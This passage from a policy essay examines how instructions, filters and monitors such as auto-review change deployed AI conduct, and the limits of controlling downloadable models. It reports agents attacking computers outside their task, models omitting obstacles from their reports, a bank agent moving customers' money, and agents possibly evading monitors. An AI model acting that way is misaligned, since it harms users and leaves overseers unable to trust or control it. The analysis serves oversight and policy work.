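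### How far a model's surroundings change its conduct

OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o was to change its instructions, and xAI relied heavily on filters. Instructions and filters are both quick to change, and some evidence suggests that they can have large effects.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers that are not part of its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the setup and instructions of a finished product instead of the short, general instructions used in research. OpenAI also tested *auto-review*, a safeguard in which a second model checks each action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In each record of the incident that OpenAI tested, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

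Instructions may also make a model more candid. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

These results support the design view, since the same model behaves very differently in different systems. They also give OpenAI a duty to pass on information. The bank's software firm does not get ChatGPT's instructions when it buys access to the underlying model, so its product may behave more like the research version. OpenAI can tell such firms which instructions made the difference, so the firms can test whether those instructions work in their own products.

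The 100-fold figure is hard to use without the rates behind it. If a model attacked in 50% of runs before the change and 0.5% afterwards, a million runs would still include 5,000 attacks. If the rates were 1% and 0.01%, a million runs would include 100. OpenAI also writes that the rate "can" fall by this much, which may describe the best result rather than the usual one. It credits ChatGPT's setup in one passage and Codex's in another. Because the setup and the instructions changed together, nobody can tell which of them caused the drop.

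Small samples are a problem here, as in red-teaming. A model that attacked in 10% of runs before a change and in none of 300 runs afterwards could still have a true attack rate of about 1%, only a tenfold improvement.

OpenAI designed its test after the incident to measure behaviour it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about faults that nobody has seen yet. The agents in the old records were also not trying to get past auto-review, because it was not running. Agents that encounter it during a task might look for ways to evade it.

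Even a direct instruction sometimes fails, as UK AISI found when it told Mythos 5 not to attack. An instruction leaves the model's tendency in place, so the behaviour may return when someone rewrites the instructions or puts the model into a different product.

### Models that nobody can recall

Filters and instructions work only if someone controls the running model. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and some developers let anyone download them. The developer cannot add a filter to the downloaded copies, replace them or see what people do with them.

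A developer that has released a model for download can publish a corrected version, but the holders decide whether to install it. Careful firms probably will. Someone who downloaded the model to make abusive images has good reason to keep the old version, so the people who install the correction are mostly those who would not have misused the model.

Williams and colleagues warn that modified models may be more dangerous if the original was highly capable or its weights are public. They cite research in which people cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 models. Public weights also limit what a court can remedy. An American class action over sexual images of children accuses both xAI and Stability AI, which has released image models for download (Michigan Public, 2026). A court could order xAI to change Grok for everyone. If some of the images came from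 downloaded models, an order against Stability AI could compensate victims and restrict future releases, but it could not change the copies on other people's computers.

A developer should be more cautious about a release it cannot reverse than about one it can undo in a day. Before publishing a model's weights, it should test the model as a hostile user would run it, with the filters and safety training removed. If the result is unacceptable, the developer can try to remove the dangerous ability, for example by leaving certain images out of the training data, although a skilled person might train the ability back in.

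A developer can also offer the model through its own service for a while before releasing the weights. GPT-4o's flattery became clear within three days of launch, so even a short trial would reveal some faults that tests had missed. A trial would not reveal everything, because people who intend serious abuse may wait until they can run the model unmonitored.

These duties have drawbacks. Downloadable models protect the privacy of a bank's customers, and no supplier can suddenly change them. Small developers might be unable to afford months of testing and hosting, and would then never release their models.

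Once a model's weights are public, only companies that distribute copies or provide services to the people using them can still limit its use. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, which stops new downloads from that site. A cloud company can shut down a service that runs the model on its machines. App stores can threaten to remove an app, as Apple privately did with Grok in January, according to The Next Web. None of these companies can do anything about a copy on a private computer.

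Research on politicians suggests where such duties might help. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites that carry sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. The count is broad, since only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Sites had put links to image-making tools on pages about 22 members.

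Most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them outside the EU, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues would therefore require hosts, app stores, payment firms and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and would extend the nudification ban to the misuse of downloadable models. They also want search engines to remove all results from sites that the authorities have seized. Search results for 26 members still included records from sites that had gone offline.

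Such duties are reasonable when the host can see the problem, as it can if a model's page advertises that the model undresses people in images. With a general-purpose image model, the host has no such sign. If hosts had to rule out every possible misuse, they would probably refuse many useful models. A fairer rule would require them to act quickly on a well-founded complaint and to warn other hosts, because anyone with a copy of the model can upload it elsewhere.

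### Speed and thoroughness

The deployer can usually act fastest on a fault in one service, provided it knows about the fault and has staff to take over the work. When a fault affects thousands of services, the developer of a hosted model can be faster, because it can restore an earlier version for everyone without waiting for each deployer to notice. The developer can also repair a model's tendencies most thoroughly, since only it can retrain the original. But retraining would not have removed the bank's old leaflet, and the bank's own repair of that fault was both the fastest and the most thorough.

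Whoever can act fastest should act without waiting to settle who was at fault. Taking away the agent's permission to make transfers does the bank little harm and is not an admission of fault. OpenAI's new rule that staff pause a test when in doubt follows the same logic.

A quick repair can also leave the underlying problem unreported. Once the bank's agent can no longer move money, the complaints stop and the bank has little reason to tell anyone what happened. The software firm goes on selling the agent, the developer never learns about the model's tendency, and agents at other banks can still move their customers' savings. The contract could prevent this by requiring the bank to report every emergency restriction to the firm, and the firm to forward the report to the developer. It could also require the bank to keep the restriction until the repaired agent has answered the customer's original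 question without moving her money.
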